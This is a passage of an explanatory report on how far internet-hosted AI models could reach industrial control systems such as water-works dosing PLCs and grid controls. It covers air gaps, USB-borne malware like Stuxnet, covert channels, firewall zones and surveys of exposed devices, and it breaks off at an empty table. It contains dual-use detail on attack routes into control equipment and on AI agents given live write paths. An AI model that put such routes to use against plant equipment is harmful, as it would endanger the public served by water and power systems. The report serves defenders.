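# Network separation, remote access and cloud rules between industrial control systems and internet-hosted AI

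## Control equipment, its networks and what it takes to send it a command

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and run physical processes, as opposed to the information technology (IT) of an office. It opens breakers on power grids, maintains pressure in pipelines and doses chemicals into drinking water. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says these systems were once isolated and ran on specialised hardware with proprietary protocols. Standard computers, links to business systems and remote access have since removed much of that isolation. The most capable AI models run in their providers' data centres, and customers use them over the internet. Whether such a model could change what a pump or a breaker does depends on the networks in between and on which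 messages the equipment will accept.

### A dosing pump at a water works

At a water works that disinfects its supply with chlorine, for example, a small dosing pump injects chlorine solution into the main, and a sensor further down the pipe measures how much chlorine the water contains. The reading goes to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves, breakers or motors. The PLC compares the reading with a target value, called the set point, and speeds the pump up or slows it down. Engineers call this a closed loop because the sensor measures the result of each correction and the PLC uses that reading to make the next one. The works could also run the pump at a fixed rate whatever the sensor shows (an open loop), or have a person switch it by hand.

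A works that treats 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour and holds 1 milligram of chlorine per litre needs about 1 kilogram of chlorine an hour, not counting what reactions in the water use up. If someone raises the set point to 3 milligrams, the PLC will pump in about three times as much, up to any limit imposed by the pump or the program. This can happen without any malfunction, because the PLC is controlling the dose to match an incorrect set point.

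Several other machines work with the PLC. An operator watches the process on a screen, called a human-machine interface, and can use it to enter a new set point. The screen is connected to the server of a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, the central system operators use to watch and command many remote sites. In NIST's example, the server collects data from its field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends them new set points when required. A data server, or historian, stores the readings. Engineers use software on an engineering workstation to write the PLC's program and load it. The office network, used for email, billing and maintenance planning, is outside the plant network, and the internet is outside both.

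Industrial control networks are usually described as a stack of numbered levels, as in the joint guidance on AI in OT from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies. Sensors and pumps are at level 0, PLCs at level 1, operator screens and SCADA systems at level 2, and site-wide systems such as the historian at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. Security engineers use segmentation, which means dividing the stack into parts and limiting what may pass between them, often with a buffer network between office and plant. In this model, a message from the internet has to pass through every level to reach a pump, but real layouts can be looser. In one of NIST's sample SCADA systems, which shows a typical layout rather than a secure one, the corporate network has access to every control centre, and staff can log in to field sites remotely to fix faults.

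### Read paths and write paths

A read path carries data from control equipment to another system. A write path lets another system change a set point, command, configuration or program in that equipment. The water works has one main read path, from sensor to PLC to SCADA server to historian to office, and several write paths. A person at the operator's screen can change the set point or stop the pump, but this leaves the PLC's program unchanged, including any cap on the dose that an engineer wrote into it. A person at the engineering workstation can replace the whole program, including the cap. NIST advises owners to keep a PLC's key switch in the "Run" position except while someone is programming it. On many models, that position blocks a new program but still allows a new set point.

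Sending a command to a PLC requires a network route to it, software that supports its protocol and, on some equipment, a login. Often no login is required. Modbus, a standard industrial protocol, has none in its basic form, so a PLC that uses it will accept a well-formed command from any machine that can reach it over the network. Much of the security of older equipment therefore depends on keeping other machines off its network.

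Over an ordinary network connection, messages travel both ways even when a program only reads data, because it sends a request in and gets an answer back. Only the configuration of the software at each end makes the connection read-only, unless the owner has installed hardware that physically passes data in one direction. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that the plant push its data out to an AI system, so that the AI system never holds a standing connection into the plant.

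People can also connect the two paths. NIST lists sending inaccurate information to operators as a possible incident, which may lead them to take the wrong action. If an operator raises the chlorine dose because of a false low reading, the command is still authorised.

### How fast the grid's controls act

A power grid has the same parts as the water works, but they are spread over a continent and work at very different speeds. The fastest are protection relays, which detect a short circuit and trip a breaker before the current destroys equipment. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Automatic Control Systems* (2021), most modern relays need about 5 milliseconds to detect a fault, and some advanced ones need 2. Relays rely almost entirely on local measurements, as do governors, which adjust a generator's output when the grid's frequency drifts. With a common governor setting (a "droop"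 of 5%), a fall of 0.06 hertz on a 60-hertz grid raises a plant's output by 2% of its rating, without any messages between plants.

Slower corrections come from control centres. North America has roughly 100 balancing areas, each responsible for matching supply and demand within its borders. Each area's control centre typically refreshes its measurements every four seconds, works out how far the area is off balance and adjusts the generators that take part in automatic generation control (AGC). *AGC Frequency Control*, an inventory of the messages in one such system, lists set points sent to generators every 2 to 5 seconds and new base points, the output levels around which those corrections move, sent every five minutes. The five-minute interval fits the market timetable. *RTO in America*, from the US energy regulator FERC, gives 5 to 15 minutes as the usual interval at which regional grid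 operators adjust to events such as an unplanned plant outage. Most of the trading happens earlier, in a day-ahead market where, according to FERC, the grid operator picks the cheapest mix of plants for each hour of the following day.

Controls that need to act fast are usually local. Long-distance communication is not quick or dependable enough for a relay's work, so wide-area controls tend to be slower. One exception is a scheme on the lines that carry power from the Pacific Northwest to California. Engineers arm it in advance, and if a line is lost, it uses dedicated communication links to cut hydroelectric output in the north and trip aqueduct pumps in the south.

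A model at the other end of an internet connection is far too slow to do a relay's job, but that delay does little to limit whether it can change the relay's settings. The U.S. Department of Energy lists remote updating of settings among the features that came with digital relays, and a setting changed days earlier governs what the relay does in 5 milliseconds. The five-minute and day-ahead layers are slow enough for almost any computer to take part in.

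If the communications behind frequency control failed completely, power plants would continue at their last assigned set points and their governors would keep the system stable, though the risk would grow the longer the outage lasted. This fallback offers less protection against a control centre that sends wrong set points, because a plant on automatic control is meant to follow them.

### What a hosted model is and how its output travels

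A hosted model is an AI model that runs in a provider's data centre and is used over a network, rather than installed on a company's own site. The models at issue are mostly large language models, which take in text and other data and return text. If a model produces the sentence "raise the chlorine set point to 1.2", nothing happens until a person acts on it or a program turns it into a message the PLC will accept. A program that does this is called an AI agent. It passes the model's output to other programs as actions and feeds the results back to the model. What a hosted model can do therefore depends on the software around it and the logins that software holds.

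CISA and ASD's ACSC note that AI at levels 0 to 3 is typically predictive machine learning, and that some modern PLCs run small, pre-trained predictive models on the device itself, for example to spot anomalies. The agencies place language models in the business levels, where the models might work on data exported from the plant. A small model inside a PLC needs no internet connection, so it raises none of the questions about distance.

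A hosted model can stand in four different relations to the dosing pump.

An internet-hosted AI model can read a plant's data without sending commands to its equipment. For example, the historian, a database of the plant's operating records, can send copies of those records to a cloud service, where a model looks for signs that a pump is wearing out. Such uses are common. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) lists maintenance prioritisation and demand forecasting among the ways electric utilities now use AI. Nothing at the plant changes unless someone acts on the model's results.

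The model can advise an operator without sending commands itself. For example, it recommends a higher dose, and the operator agrees and types in the number. The operator controls the write path, so the safeguard is the operator's judgement, which will vary in quality. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it, and that a language model can fabricate a plausible but false answer. They say such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to reconstruct afterwards what an AI system had read and done, or why.

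A person can carry in a file that the model wrote. For example, an engineer asks a hosted model for a new PLC program, takes it into the plant on a laptop and loads it from the engineering workstation. This route needs no network connection between the model and the plant, so it works even across an air gap, the absence of any physical or automated connection between two systems. The program then runs in the PLC on every cycle, perhaps for years. However, the model has only one attempt, because it gets no feedback on what the pump did, and the engineer can read and test the code before loading it.

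The model can also write through a live connection, where software passes its output to the SCADA server or the PLC and the set point changes without anyone approving that particular change. Of the four, only this one could let a model act, observe the effect and act again within minutes. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge owners to limit such active control unless a human is in the loop, and caution that problems can escalate before operators notice. An owner might set up the connection on purpose. An intruder who broke into the SCADA server would have much the same connection and could use it through an AI agent.

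### The argument that hosted AI cannot reach control equipment

There is a natural case for thinking that none of this should cause much worry about the equipment that matters. It has four premises.

1. Control equipment sits on networks with no connection to the internet.
2. Where a connection exists, it lets data out and no commands in.
3. Rules keep cloud services out of the control systems that matter most.
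4. A hosted model can send commands only where an operator has given it a route.

Therefore a hosted model cannot reach control equipment.

Each premise is a fallback in case the ones before it don't hold. If a plant has no outside connection, premise 1 is enough. Premise 2 is that if the historian sends data to the office, nothing can come back the same way. Premise 3 covers systems with two-way connections. Its main example is NERC CIP, the mandatory cybersecurity standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes for the North American high-voltage grid. Premise 4 is that intelligence alone does not give a model a login, however the network is set up.

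The nuclear industry publicly defends premises 1 and 2 for its own plants. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the US trade body, states in *Cybersecurity* that hardware at every plant keeps the safety and security systems from connecting to the internet, directly or through another system, and that data in the plant "only goes one way: out". Its *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants* names air gaps as one way to isolate key control systems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inspects the plants, agrees that the systems are isolated but is more careful about what this achieves. Its *Backgrounder on Cyber Security* says isolation protects against "many cyber threats", and the NRC still requires every power reactor to carry out a cybersecurity plan. All three texts concern intruders in general, and none mentions AI.

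This evidence offers real but limited support. The Nuclear Energy Institute lists the design of plants as "islands of operation" among the protections unique to nuclear power, so by the industry's own account one cannot assume the same of a water works or a wind farm. The institute's claim also covers only safety and security systems, not all the equipment at a nuclear site.

The argument also has a logical gap. Under premise 4, an operator could give a model a route, so the conclusion follows only if the other premises ensure that no operator of important equipment does so. CISA and ASD's ACSC report that some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to function, so an operator might provide a route without quite meaning to. Premise 4 also doesn't cover routes that an intruder takes.

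The argument also depends heavily on what "reach" means. If it means a live write path, the premises are at least relevant, and the evidence on networks, rules and break-ins can settle whether they are true. But if it means any way a model's output ends up controlling the pump, the conclusion would be false even if premises 1 and 2 held at every plant, because the engineer with the laptop can transfer the output without a live connection.

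## Air gaps and what crosses them

Premise 1 is that control equipment sits on networks with no connection to the internet. People usually call this separation an air gap, but they use the term so loosely that two engineers can agree a plant has one while picturing different wiring.

### What counts as an air gap

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (RFC 4949; Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that are "not connected physically" and where any logical connection "is not automated", so data crosses only when a person moves it. In Shirey's example, someone carries a disk between two computers on opposite sides of a room.

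By this definition, an air gap is a relation between two systems. A PLC can be air-gapped from the office while a cable connects it to a vendor's computer in another city, so "air-gapped" means little unless the other system is named. Shirey also calls the gap an interface, and the example describes data crossing it.

NIST's guide to OT security has no glossary entry for "air gap". It instead uses the term "isolation" for what firewalls and gateways do when they monitor traffic between parts of a network and let through only what the owner has authorised. A manager who calls a control network isolated may therefore be correct even if the network has a live connection.

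People loosely call several other arrangements air gaps. In a virtual local area network (VLAN), one switch carries the traffic of several networks and labels it to keep them apart, so the separation depends on configuration and the hardware is shared. NIST considers VLANs cost-effective but suggests physically separate switches for the most critical devices, such as those that support safety systems. TechTarget's *air gapping* also lists "logical air gaps", which separate systems on the same network by means such as encryption and access rules. These are not air gaps by Shirey's definition. A PLC that can't be seen from the internet is not necessarily air-gapped either. Counts of exposed devices, which the next section covers, include only equipment that responds to unsolicited connections, and a PLC that never responds may still send messages to its manufacturer every minute.

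A plant's drawings may show an air gap even though the contractor who installed a dosing PLC twenty years ago left a telephone modem on it for support calls, and everybody has since forgotten about it. The phone line is a physical connection and the modem answers automatically, so there is no air gap. A cellular modem, a device that figures in attacks described later, has no wire, so someone who read only the first of Shirey's conditions might let it pass. People who write security rules for web certificate issuers ran into this problem in 2022, and Ben Wilson suggested adding the words "or wirelessly" (Josefowitz, 2022, *Definition of "Air Gapped"*). The addition is clearer, but a radio link that answers automatically already fails Shirey's requirement that the connection not be automated.

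A plant that brings in outside software on a USB stick every month is still air-gapped, because a person carries the update in by hand rather than sending it over a network connection.

An engineer's laptop that is used on both networks is the hardest case to classify. It may be on the office network on Monday and cabled to the PLC on Tuesday, without the two networks ever being connected to each other. But the engineer controls only when the laptop is connected to the plant, and does not know everything that is on it. A malicious program could copy itself to the plant from a laptop that the engineer carried in. This is probably best described as a badly kept air gap. If the laptop stays on the office Wi-Fi while it is cabled to the PLC, there is no air gap until the engineer unplugs the cable.

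### How many plants have one

The best argument that real air gaps are rare is that control systems need a steady supply of files, such as revised logic from an engineering consultant, operating system patches, virus signatures and new recipes from the laboratory. If the owner removes the network cable, staff have to carry these files in on USB sticks and laptops, which are harder to track than one supervised connection. So owners tend to keep the cable, and some vendors have stopped recommending air gaps. In 2011 Siemens told owners of one line of its PLCs that they could isolate the controllers with an air gap, then withdrew the advice a few months later. NIST recommends separate networks for plant and office, but accepts that practical considerations such as installation cost often make some connection between them necessary.

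The best-known numbers come from May 2011 testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives by Sean McGurk, who then ran the US Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity operations centre. He said that in hundreds of vulnerability assessments at private companies, the department had never found the operations network separated from the office network. It found 11 direct connections between the two on average, and up to 250 in extreme cases. Since office networks are online, each of these connected the operations network to the internet at least indirectly.

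The department found no air gaps in hundreds of assessments, but it did not pick the companies at random. Companies generally asked for these assessments, and the sort of site that keeps a strict gap may have been less likely to ask. If a random sample of 300 companies had turned up no gaps, one could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of companies had one. The testimony is also fifteen years old, and McGurk counted connections without saying what each one let through. One of the 11 might have been a well-configured firewall that passed only temperature readings. The testimony is strong evidence against premise 1 as a general claim but provides very little evidence about premise 2, that connections let data out and no commands in.

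Some sites do keep real air gaps. The clearest public example is the nuclear industry, which claims to have them around its safety and security systems. Attackers' efforts to cross air gaps are also indirect evidence that they exist. The Slovak security company ESET (2021) counted 17 sets of malicious software designed for air-gapped networks, which nobody would have built if there were no such networks worth entering. The count doesn't show how many of those networks belonged to power stations or water works rather than ministries.

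No public count of air-gapped plants seems to exist, and a reliable one would be difficult to make. Internet scans cannot detect equipment behind a gap. Security companies learn much of what they know from reports that their products send back, and ESET points out that products inside an isolated network send none. The remaining source is the plants' owners, who would not report a modem they had forgotten. A reasonable guess is that gaps are the exception in water, power and manufacturing and much more common around nuclear safety systems.

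### Malware that travels by USB stick

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, is the standard example of an attack across an air gap. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control network had no internet connection. It got in on removable drives, using a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files to run code without the user opening anything. It then searched for a particular arrangement of Siemens PLCs and altered their programs so that the centrifuges ran at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. By a common estimate, Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges.

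Stuxnet's makers could not count on controlling it once it was inside the plant, so they programmed the whole attack in advance. This was possible only because they knew the plant's equipment in detail.

Sabotage is unusual among tools built to cross air gaps. All 17 in ESET's comparison did some form of espionage, and ESET mentions sabotage in at least one case. All attacked Windows computers and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. More than three quarters used malicious shortcut files or files that start automatically when someone plugs in the drive to get in or spread further. A group that researchers call GoldenJackal, whose methods became public in 2024, also used USB drives to steal files from isolated government computers.

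Most of these tools let a remote attacker communicate with a computer behind the air gap. The attacker first infects an ordinary office computer, for example with a malicious email attachment. When someone plugs a USB drive into that computer, the malware copies itself to the drive. The person then carries the drive across the gap, where the malware runs on the isolated machine and saves what it collects in a hidden part of the drive. When the drive returns to the office computer, the malware there sends the results to the attacker over the internet. In a few cases, ESET found no internet-connected computer in the chain, which suggests the attackers had a collaborator on site.

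About half of the 17 could only send information out, and they carried out a fixed list of tasks that the attacker could not change. The others could also bring in commands on the drive. Most supported only a few, such as stealing files that match a pattern or running a program stored on the drive. But an attacker who can run any program on an engineering workstation has most of what they need for a write path to the PLCs.

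An attack carried by USB stick is slow. If a technician takes the same stick in once a month, the attacker gets about twelve exchanges a year. A hosted model directing such an attack would get some feedback, but an operator would have weeks between orders to notice a wrong chlorine level.

ESET could only compare tools that someone had discovered. Several had run for years before anyone exposed them, and researchers know three of the 17 only from Vault 7, a leak of hacking documents from the US Central Intelligence Agency, with no sample to examine. All 17 relied on USB drives, which may partly reflect what defenders know how to find.

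Equipment behind a gap is also likely to be out of date. NIST notes that isolated systems may not need immediate patching, which is sensible as long as nothing gets in. Microsoft fixed more than ten critical flaws in shortcut files in the decade before ESET's survey, and a computer that misses the updates keeps the flaws. Once a worm has crossed the gap, a barrier at the edge of the network doesn't stop it from spreading among the machines inside. ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas says a gap gives extra protection but doesn't stop attackers from "preying on outdated systems or poor employee habits".

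### Heat, radio and other laboratory channels

Data can also cross an air gap without anyone carrying it. Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel has demonstrated many such covert channels. In an experiment called AirHopper, a mobile phone up to 7 metres away received 13 to 60 bytes a second through radio signals from a computer's display equipment. In another, BitWhisper, two computers about 40 centimetres apart exchanged up to 8 bits an hour by heating up and sensing each other's temperature.

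A page of 2,000 characters takes about half a minute to send at AirHopper's top speed and 83 days at BitWhisper's. Slow transmission limits data theft more than it limits commands, because commands are short. A new set point fits into 16 bits, which even BitWhisper's heat channel could deliver in two hours.

Covert channels are hard to use mainly because both computers must already be running the researchers' software. A covert channel is a way to communicate with malware that has crossed the gap by some other means, such as a USB stick or an insider, and it needs a receiver nearby. ESET found no actual or suspected use of one by any of the 17 tools. People have alleged sightings elsewhere, but nobody had published a peer-reviewed analysis of one by 2021. ESET advises dealing with USB drives first, which seems right for a water works.

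### Files that an engineer carries in

Most of what crosses an air gap is legitimate material that staff carry across because the plant needs it. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) gives typical uses of portable storage, such as updating the firmware (built-in software) of a device in an isolated network and taking logs out so that someone elsewhere can diagnose a fault. Its recommended precautions include using only drives the organisation owns, scanning them before and after use, and closing unneeded ports, with epoxy if necessary. NIST also advises checking a file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. If the hash at the plant matches the sender's, nobody has altered the file on the way.

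All these precautions concern the drive and its transfer. A PLC program drafted by a hosted model would pass every one of them even if it contained a mistake, since it isn't malware and the hash check only confirms that the file hasn't changed since the engineer saved it.

Suppose the engineer at the water works asks a model for a new dosing routine that rejects any set point above 3 milligrams per litre. The draft includes the cap, but it also treats a zero reading from the chlorine sensor as meaning the water has no chlorine. When the sensor's cable fails one night, the reading drops to zero and the PLC runs the pump at full speed. The cap doesn't prevent this because it limits only the set point, which hasn't changed. A test with a working sensor would not have revealed the problem.

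A human programmer could make the same mistake, which is why plants have procedures for changing control logic. NIST recommends these procedures to guard against both poorly tested and malicious changes, and says owners should never test on the live system. An engineer who can get ten routines from a model in an afternoon may be tempted to review each less carefully than a routine that took a week to write, though it is unclear how often this happens at real plants.

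A program can also do deliberate harm without any outside contact. Its writer can include conditions, such as a date or a combination of readings, that determine in advance how it will respond to events the writer will never see. Stuxnet worked this way. An outsider has difficulty learning enough about the plant, but an engineer who asks a model for help may supply much of the missing information, such as the type of controller, the list of inputs and outputs, and what each pump is for. If the first draft fails, the engineer may come back with the error message. The model can then revise the program using a description of what went wrong, though it cannot observe the pump itself.

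The air gap still prevents the model from responding to what the operators do, so if one of them switches the pump to manual, the model cannot counter it. Otherwise, protection against files that staff carry in on purpose depends on how well the engineer reviews them.

### Unplugging in a crisis

An owner who finds a permanent air gap impractical can still plan to create one in an emergency. In May 2021, a ransomware attack led the operator of a large US fuel pipeline to shut it down. CISA and the FBI then advised owners to identify how their office and plant networks depend on each other, to prepare workarounds or manual controls so that they could disconnect the plant network if the connection became dangerous, and to test the manual controls regularly.

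Most plants might not be able to sustain manual operation for long. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published by the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition in November 2026, warns of AI-enabled attacks on industrial controllers. The coalition cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*).

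This figure is worrying, but it doesn't measure how many plants could disconnect. A water works that unplugs its link to the office still has its sensor, PLC and operator's screen, so the dosing loop keeps running. Staff have to take over by hand only if they no longer trust the control equipment or if it turns out to need something on the other side of the cable. The word "fully" also excludes plants that could run at reduced output. In a 2023 SANS Institute survey, 56% of organisations had a documented and practised plan for running in a reduced or manual mode during an attack. The two surveys asked different questions, so the 56% and 15% figures can't be compared directly. Even a practised plan may not work for as long as a week.

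Staff who have to take over by hand may need to do so for much longer than 48 hours. The SANS Institute (2025) surveyed more than 330 industrial security professionals and found that almost one in five incidents took over a month to remediate fully. Much of the equipment may be safe to use well before the last repair, so a plant would not necessarily need manual control for the whole month. But even a week would be longer than most respondents in the 48-hour survey thought they could fully manage.

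Hidden dependencies can make even a simple disconnection risky. Control networks often rely on servers in the office network for basic services, such as assigning network addresses or looking up machine names. Without those services, computers inside the plant may fail to connect to each other. John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that owners sometimes can't isolate old systems "without creating serious operational problems". Owners can find some of these dependencies in advance by recording all traffic between the two networks for a while, a step NIST suggests for working out firewall rules.

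Disconnection also depends on somebody noticing a problem. In the 2025 SANS survey, organisations took more than 24 hours to detect more than half of incidents, and a wrong set point can do its damage in that time. Pulling the cable stops further commands but leaves earlier ones in place, so a raised chlorine dose stays raised until someone at the plant lowers it.

### What is left of premise 1

Premise 1 is false of control equipment in general, and McGurk's testimony suggests that it was already false in 2011. It is true of some sites, and a hosted model has no live write path there unless someone has overlooked a modem, though it may still have written a program that an engineer carries in. At most other plants, a cable connects the office network to the control network, and whether a command can travel along it depends on how the owner has set up the firewall.

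## Firewalled networks and the joining of office and plant systems

A firewall checks each message against a list of rules and drops any that the rules don't permit. The plant's owner writes the rules, and owners have had good business reasons to let more messages through.

### Zones and conduits

The usual terms come from ISA/IEC 62443, an international series of standards for securing industrial control systems. A zone is a group of equipment with similar security needs, and a conduit is a controlled path for communication between zones. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance issued in January 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from six other countries, recommends this model for drawing trust boundaries inside a plant.

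Zones need not match the numbered levels of the usual industrial model. At the water works, the dosing PLC and the controller for the car-park lights are both at level 1. The owner should still put them in different zones, because a wrong command to the PLC could harm customers, while one to the lighting controller would only leave the car park dark.

For each conduit, the owner decides which machines may use it and for what, and the firewall blocks everything else. Suppose the works has 60 office computers and 40 plant machines, or 2,400 possible office-to-plant pairs. On a flat network, which has no internal divisions, the machines in every pair can exchange messages. A well-zoned works allows no direct connections between the office computers and the plant machines.

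### One reading out and one command back

Data still has to get from the plant to the office, so the owner puts a buffer network, often called a demilitarised zone or DMZ, between them. Machines on either side can connect to the buffer network, but not to machines on the other side. A simple set of rules for the water works might look like this.

| Rule | Machine that may open a connection | Destination | Purpose |
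|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SCADA server | Dosing PLC | Reading values and sending set points |
| 2 | Plant historian | Copy of the historian in the buffer network | Sending readings |
| 3 | Office dashboard | Copy of the historian in the buffer network | Looking up readings |
| 4 | Office planning program | Target server in the buffer network | Leaving a new chlorine target |
| 5 | SCADA server | Target server in the buffer network | Collecting the target |
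| 6 | Any other machine | Anywhere else | Blocked |

Suppose the chlorine sensor measures 0.9 milligrams per litre. The SCADA server requests the value from the PLC (rule 1) and passes it to the plant historian, which is in the same zone. The historian sends it to its copy in the buffer network (rule 2), and a manager's dashboard reads it from that copy (rule 3). The dashboard never contacts the plant, so an intruder who takes over the manager's computer can query only the copy. The NCSC recommends this arrangement, preferably with a one-way transfer between the two historians.

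A command can come back by a similar route. In hot weather chlorine breaks down faster, so a chemist in the office decides to raise the target to 1.2. The planning program writes that number to the target server (rule 4). Once an hour the SCADA server checks for a new target (rule 5), finds 1.2 and sends it to the PLC as a set point (rule 1).

No office machine opened a connection into the plant. The NCSC advises owners to have the plant side open all connections, because a plant that accepts none from outside gives an intruder no open port to attack. But commands can still enter the plant, because a firewall normally lets in the reply to a permitted request, and here the reply contains a new chlorine dose. An owner could truthfully call this design "outbound only" even though it contains a write path.

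The owner can limit what comes back by checking it. The NCSC recommends checks that allow only data with the expected structure and values to cross boundaries such as the one in front of a PLC. The SCADA server could reject any target that isn't a number between 0.5 and 1.5. This would stop a target of 3, but not a target of 0.5 on a day when the water needs 1.2.

### How one rule undoes the others

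Many firewalls check their rules in order and apply the first one that matches. Suppose a contractor installing a new pump gets tired of blocked connections and adds a rule at the top that lets any office machine connect to any plant machine. The contractor means to delete the rule later but forgets, which leaves all 2,400 pairs of office and plant machines open. The six original rules are still in the list and the buffer network is still on the drawings, but neither protects the PLC.

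A narrower rule can do nearly as much damage. An analyst might ask for direct access from one office computer to the PLC just to read flow rates. In Modbus, requests to read a value and commands to change one normally use the same network port, so a firewall that checks only addresses and ports will let both through. The NCSC suggests firewalls that can inspect the contents of industrial messages. Such a firewall could allow the read requests and block the write commands.

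Attackers with stolen passwords can get past well-written firewall rules too. Staff who need to work on plant equipment from the office often log in first to a jump host, a computer in the buffer network that relays their session. The firewall has to permit that session, even if an intruder is using a staff member's login. According to Dragos' *Launched* (2026), 73% of all the incidents that Dragos, a US industrial security company, has ever responded to involved compromised credentials for a jump host or a virtual private network. Using the same password for email and the SCADA server also creates a link between two zones that network diagrams don't show. Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, reports that incidents involving credentials shared between office and plant tied with ransomware as the most common type in the SANS Institute's 2026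 survey, at 31%.

There is some evidence that internal divisions help once an intruder is inside. The SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* describes attackers moving quickly from entry to impact on flat networks, while the same kinds of intrusion were slower and easier to notice where the architecture was sound. It attributes the difference to structure rather than to tools or staffing. This is plausible, but companies were not randomly assigned to flat or divided networks, and those that maintain their zones carefully are probably careful in other ways that could also explain the difference.

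### Why companies joined the two sides

Companies connected their plants because they got something for it, and the four main gains need quite different connections.

The oldest and simplest reason to connect office and plant networks is to share production data. The billing department wants to know how much water the works pumped, and planners want to know how much chlorine is left. Both need only to read plant data, which rules 2 and 3 allow.

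Predictive maintenance uses measurements to work out when a machine will need repair. A pump with a worn bearing starts to vibrate differently weeks before it fails, so the owner can replace the bearing during a planned stop. Predictive maintenance needs far more data than billing does, often from new sensors with their own small gateway computer. The data travels out of the plant, but the gateway's software also needs updates, and anyone who can install them from outside has a write path to a computer inside the plant.

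Central staffing saves the most labour. Keeping one person at a control desk day and night takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and sickness. Ten water works with one desk each need 42 people, while a shared control room with two desks needs eight or nine. To stop pumps and change doses at every site, operators in the shared room need full write access to all ten control systems, and an intruder there would have the same access.

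Cloud analytics sends plant data to a provider's data centre, where software compares the pumps at one works with thousands of similar pumps elsewhere. No single utility could make that comparison with its own records. The service extends the read path to the internet, and if it returns recommended settings that plant software applies automatically, it also creates a write path.

Each of these decisions was probably sensible by itself, and the risk comes partly from their accumulation. The NCSC wants owners to write a business case for every connection, covering its purpose, its risks, the new dependencies it creates and the senior person responsible. This would at least leave a record of why rule 5 exists after the person who asked for it has retired.

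### What surveys find behind the firewall

Several companies have tried to measure how well office and plant systems are kept apart. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on an analysis by Forescout, which sells network security products. Forescout also found that plant and medical devices often share a segment with other company equipment. The 13% is a share of segments rather than plants, so a company could isolate its one chlorine segment, leave seven unimportant ones open and score about 13%.

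Dragos' *OT Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from the Frontlines* lists poor segmentation between office and plant networks as the most common architectural weakness, found in 81% of the company's service reports for 2025. Internet-facing systems appeared in 53% of reports. As in the US government assessments from 2011, the companies in the sample had asked for the work, some of them because something had already gone wrong. Companies that never hire a specialist could have weaker security, though, so it is hard to say which way the sample is biased.

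The 81% also covers weaknesses of very different severity, and might include both a forgotten firewall rule for a printer and a completely flat network. Only 42% of the reports contained a major finding about architecture. If Dragos counts segmentation as part of architecture, then at least 39% of reports described poor segmentation but had no major architectural finding.

The SANS Institute surveys practitioners about their own organisations. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 34% of the 696 respondents to the institute's 2026 survey had experienced an incident affecting control systems in the past year. Muncaster gives 22% for the year before. With samples of this size, chance alone is unlikely to explain a 12-point rise. But people chose whether to respond, the respondents may have differed between years, and a company that improves its monitoring will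 discover incidents it would once have missed.

The survey is weaker evidence on segmentation itself. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) found that 32% of organisations had started or significantly expanded segmentation or "zero trust" projects in the previous 12 months. This figure measures recent activity rather than how many networks are segmented, so it would include a company that had just bought its first firewall but exclude one that finished dividing its network in 2019.

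Together, these numbers make it likely that weak internal separation is common, but they don't show the exact share of plants affected or how often an office computer could change a set point.

### Counting equipment on the open internet

Some control equipment is reachable directly from the internet, with no office network or buffer in front of it. Censys, a company that maps the public internet, looks for machines that respond in industrial protocols or show an operator's screen. Its *state of the internet 2026 preview* (2026) reports an average of about 134,000 distinct hosts (machines that answer at an internet address) for early 2026, up roughly 4% from about 129,000 in 2024.

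About 70% of these hosts are on consumer and mobile networks. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) explains that much of this equipment is in places such as pump houses and substations, where a cellular connection may be the only option. The IP address then belongs to the phone company, so a researcher who finds an exposed PLC may be able to warn only that company, which has no authority over the device. The water utility that operates it may never hear of the problem.

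The count includes some decoys, or honeypots, which researchers put online to attract attackers and study them. *Time-to-Lie* (2024) shows that a simple test can identify many of them. Every internet message carries a counter that drops by one at each router, and many decoys start the counter at a different value from real industrial devices. In August 2026 Censys re-examined its own hosts and removed some that were probably not real control devices. Before the removal, eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* reported that Asia's share had grown from 22.9% to 27% since 2024. After the removal, the growth was from 22% to 25%.

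Scans can also count the same machine more than once. Censys' *Identifies over 145,000 exposed Industrial Control Systems (ICS) services worldwide* (2024) counts services, and one machine can run several, so its figure can't be compared with the 134,000 to show a decline. A device on a mobile network may change its address during a long scan and be counted twice.

Many of the devices are real but control nothing dangerous. Censys examined more than 40,000 exposed US devices for its *Research Report*. Over half used protocols for building controls, such as heating and ventilation, and 18,000 were more likely to be industrial. If that proportion held worldwide in 2026, roughly 60,000 of the 134,000 hosts would be industrial equipment. This is a rough guess, since the share of building controls may differ in other countries.

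A device that answers a scan also won't necessarily accept commands. It might show a tank level to anyone but require a password for everything else, or it might be a meter with nothing to switch on or off. Censys generally can't check without trying to change something, which would be reckless and probably illegal.

Other counts differ enormously, mostly because of what their makers looked for.

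| Source | Result | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
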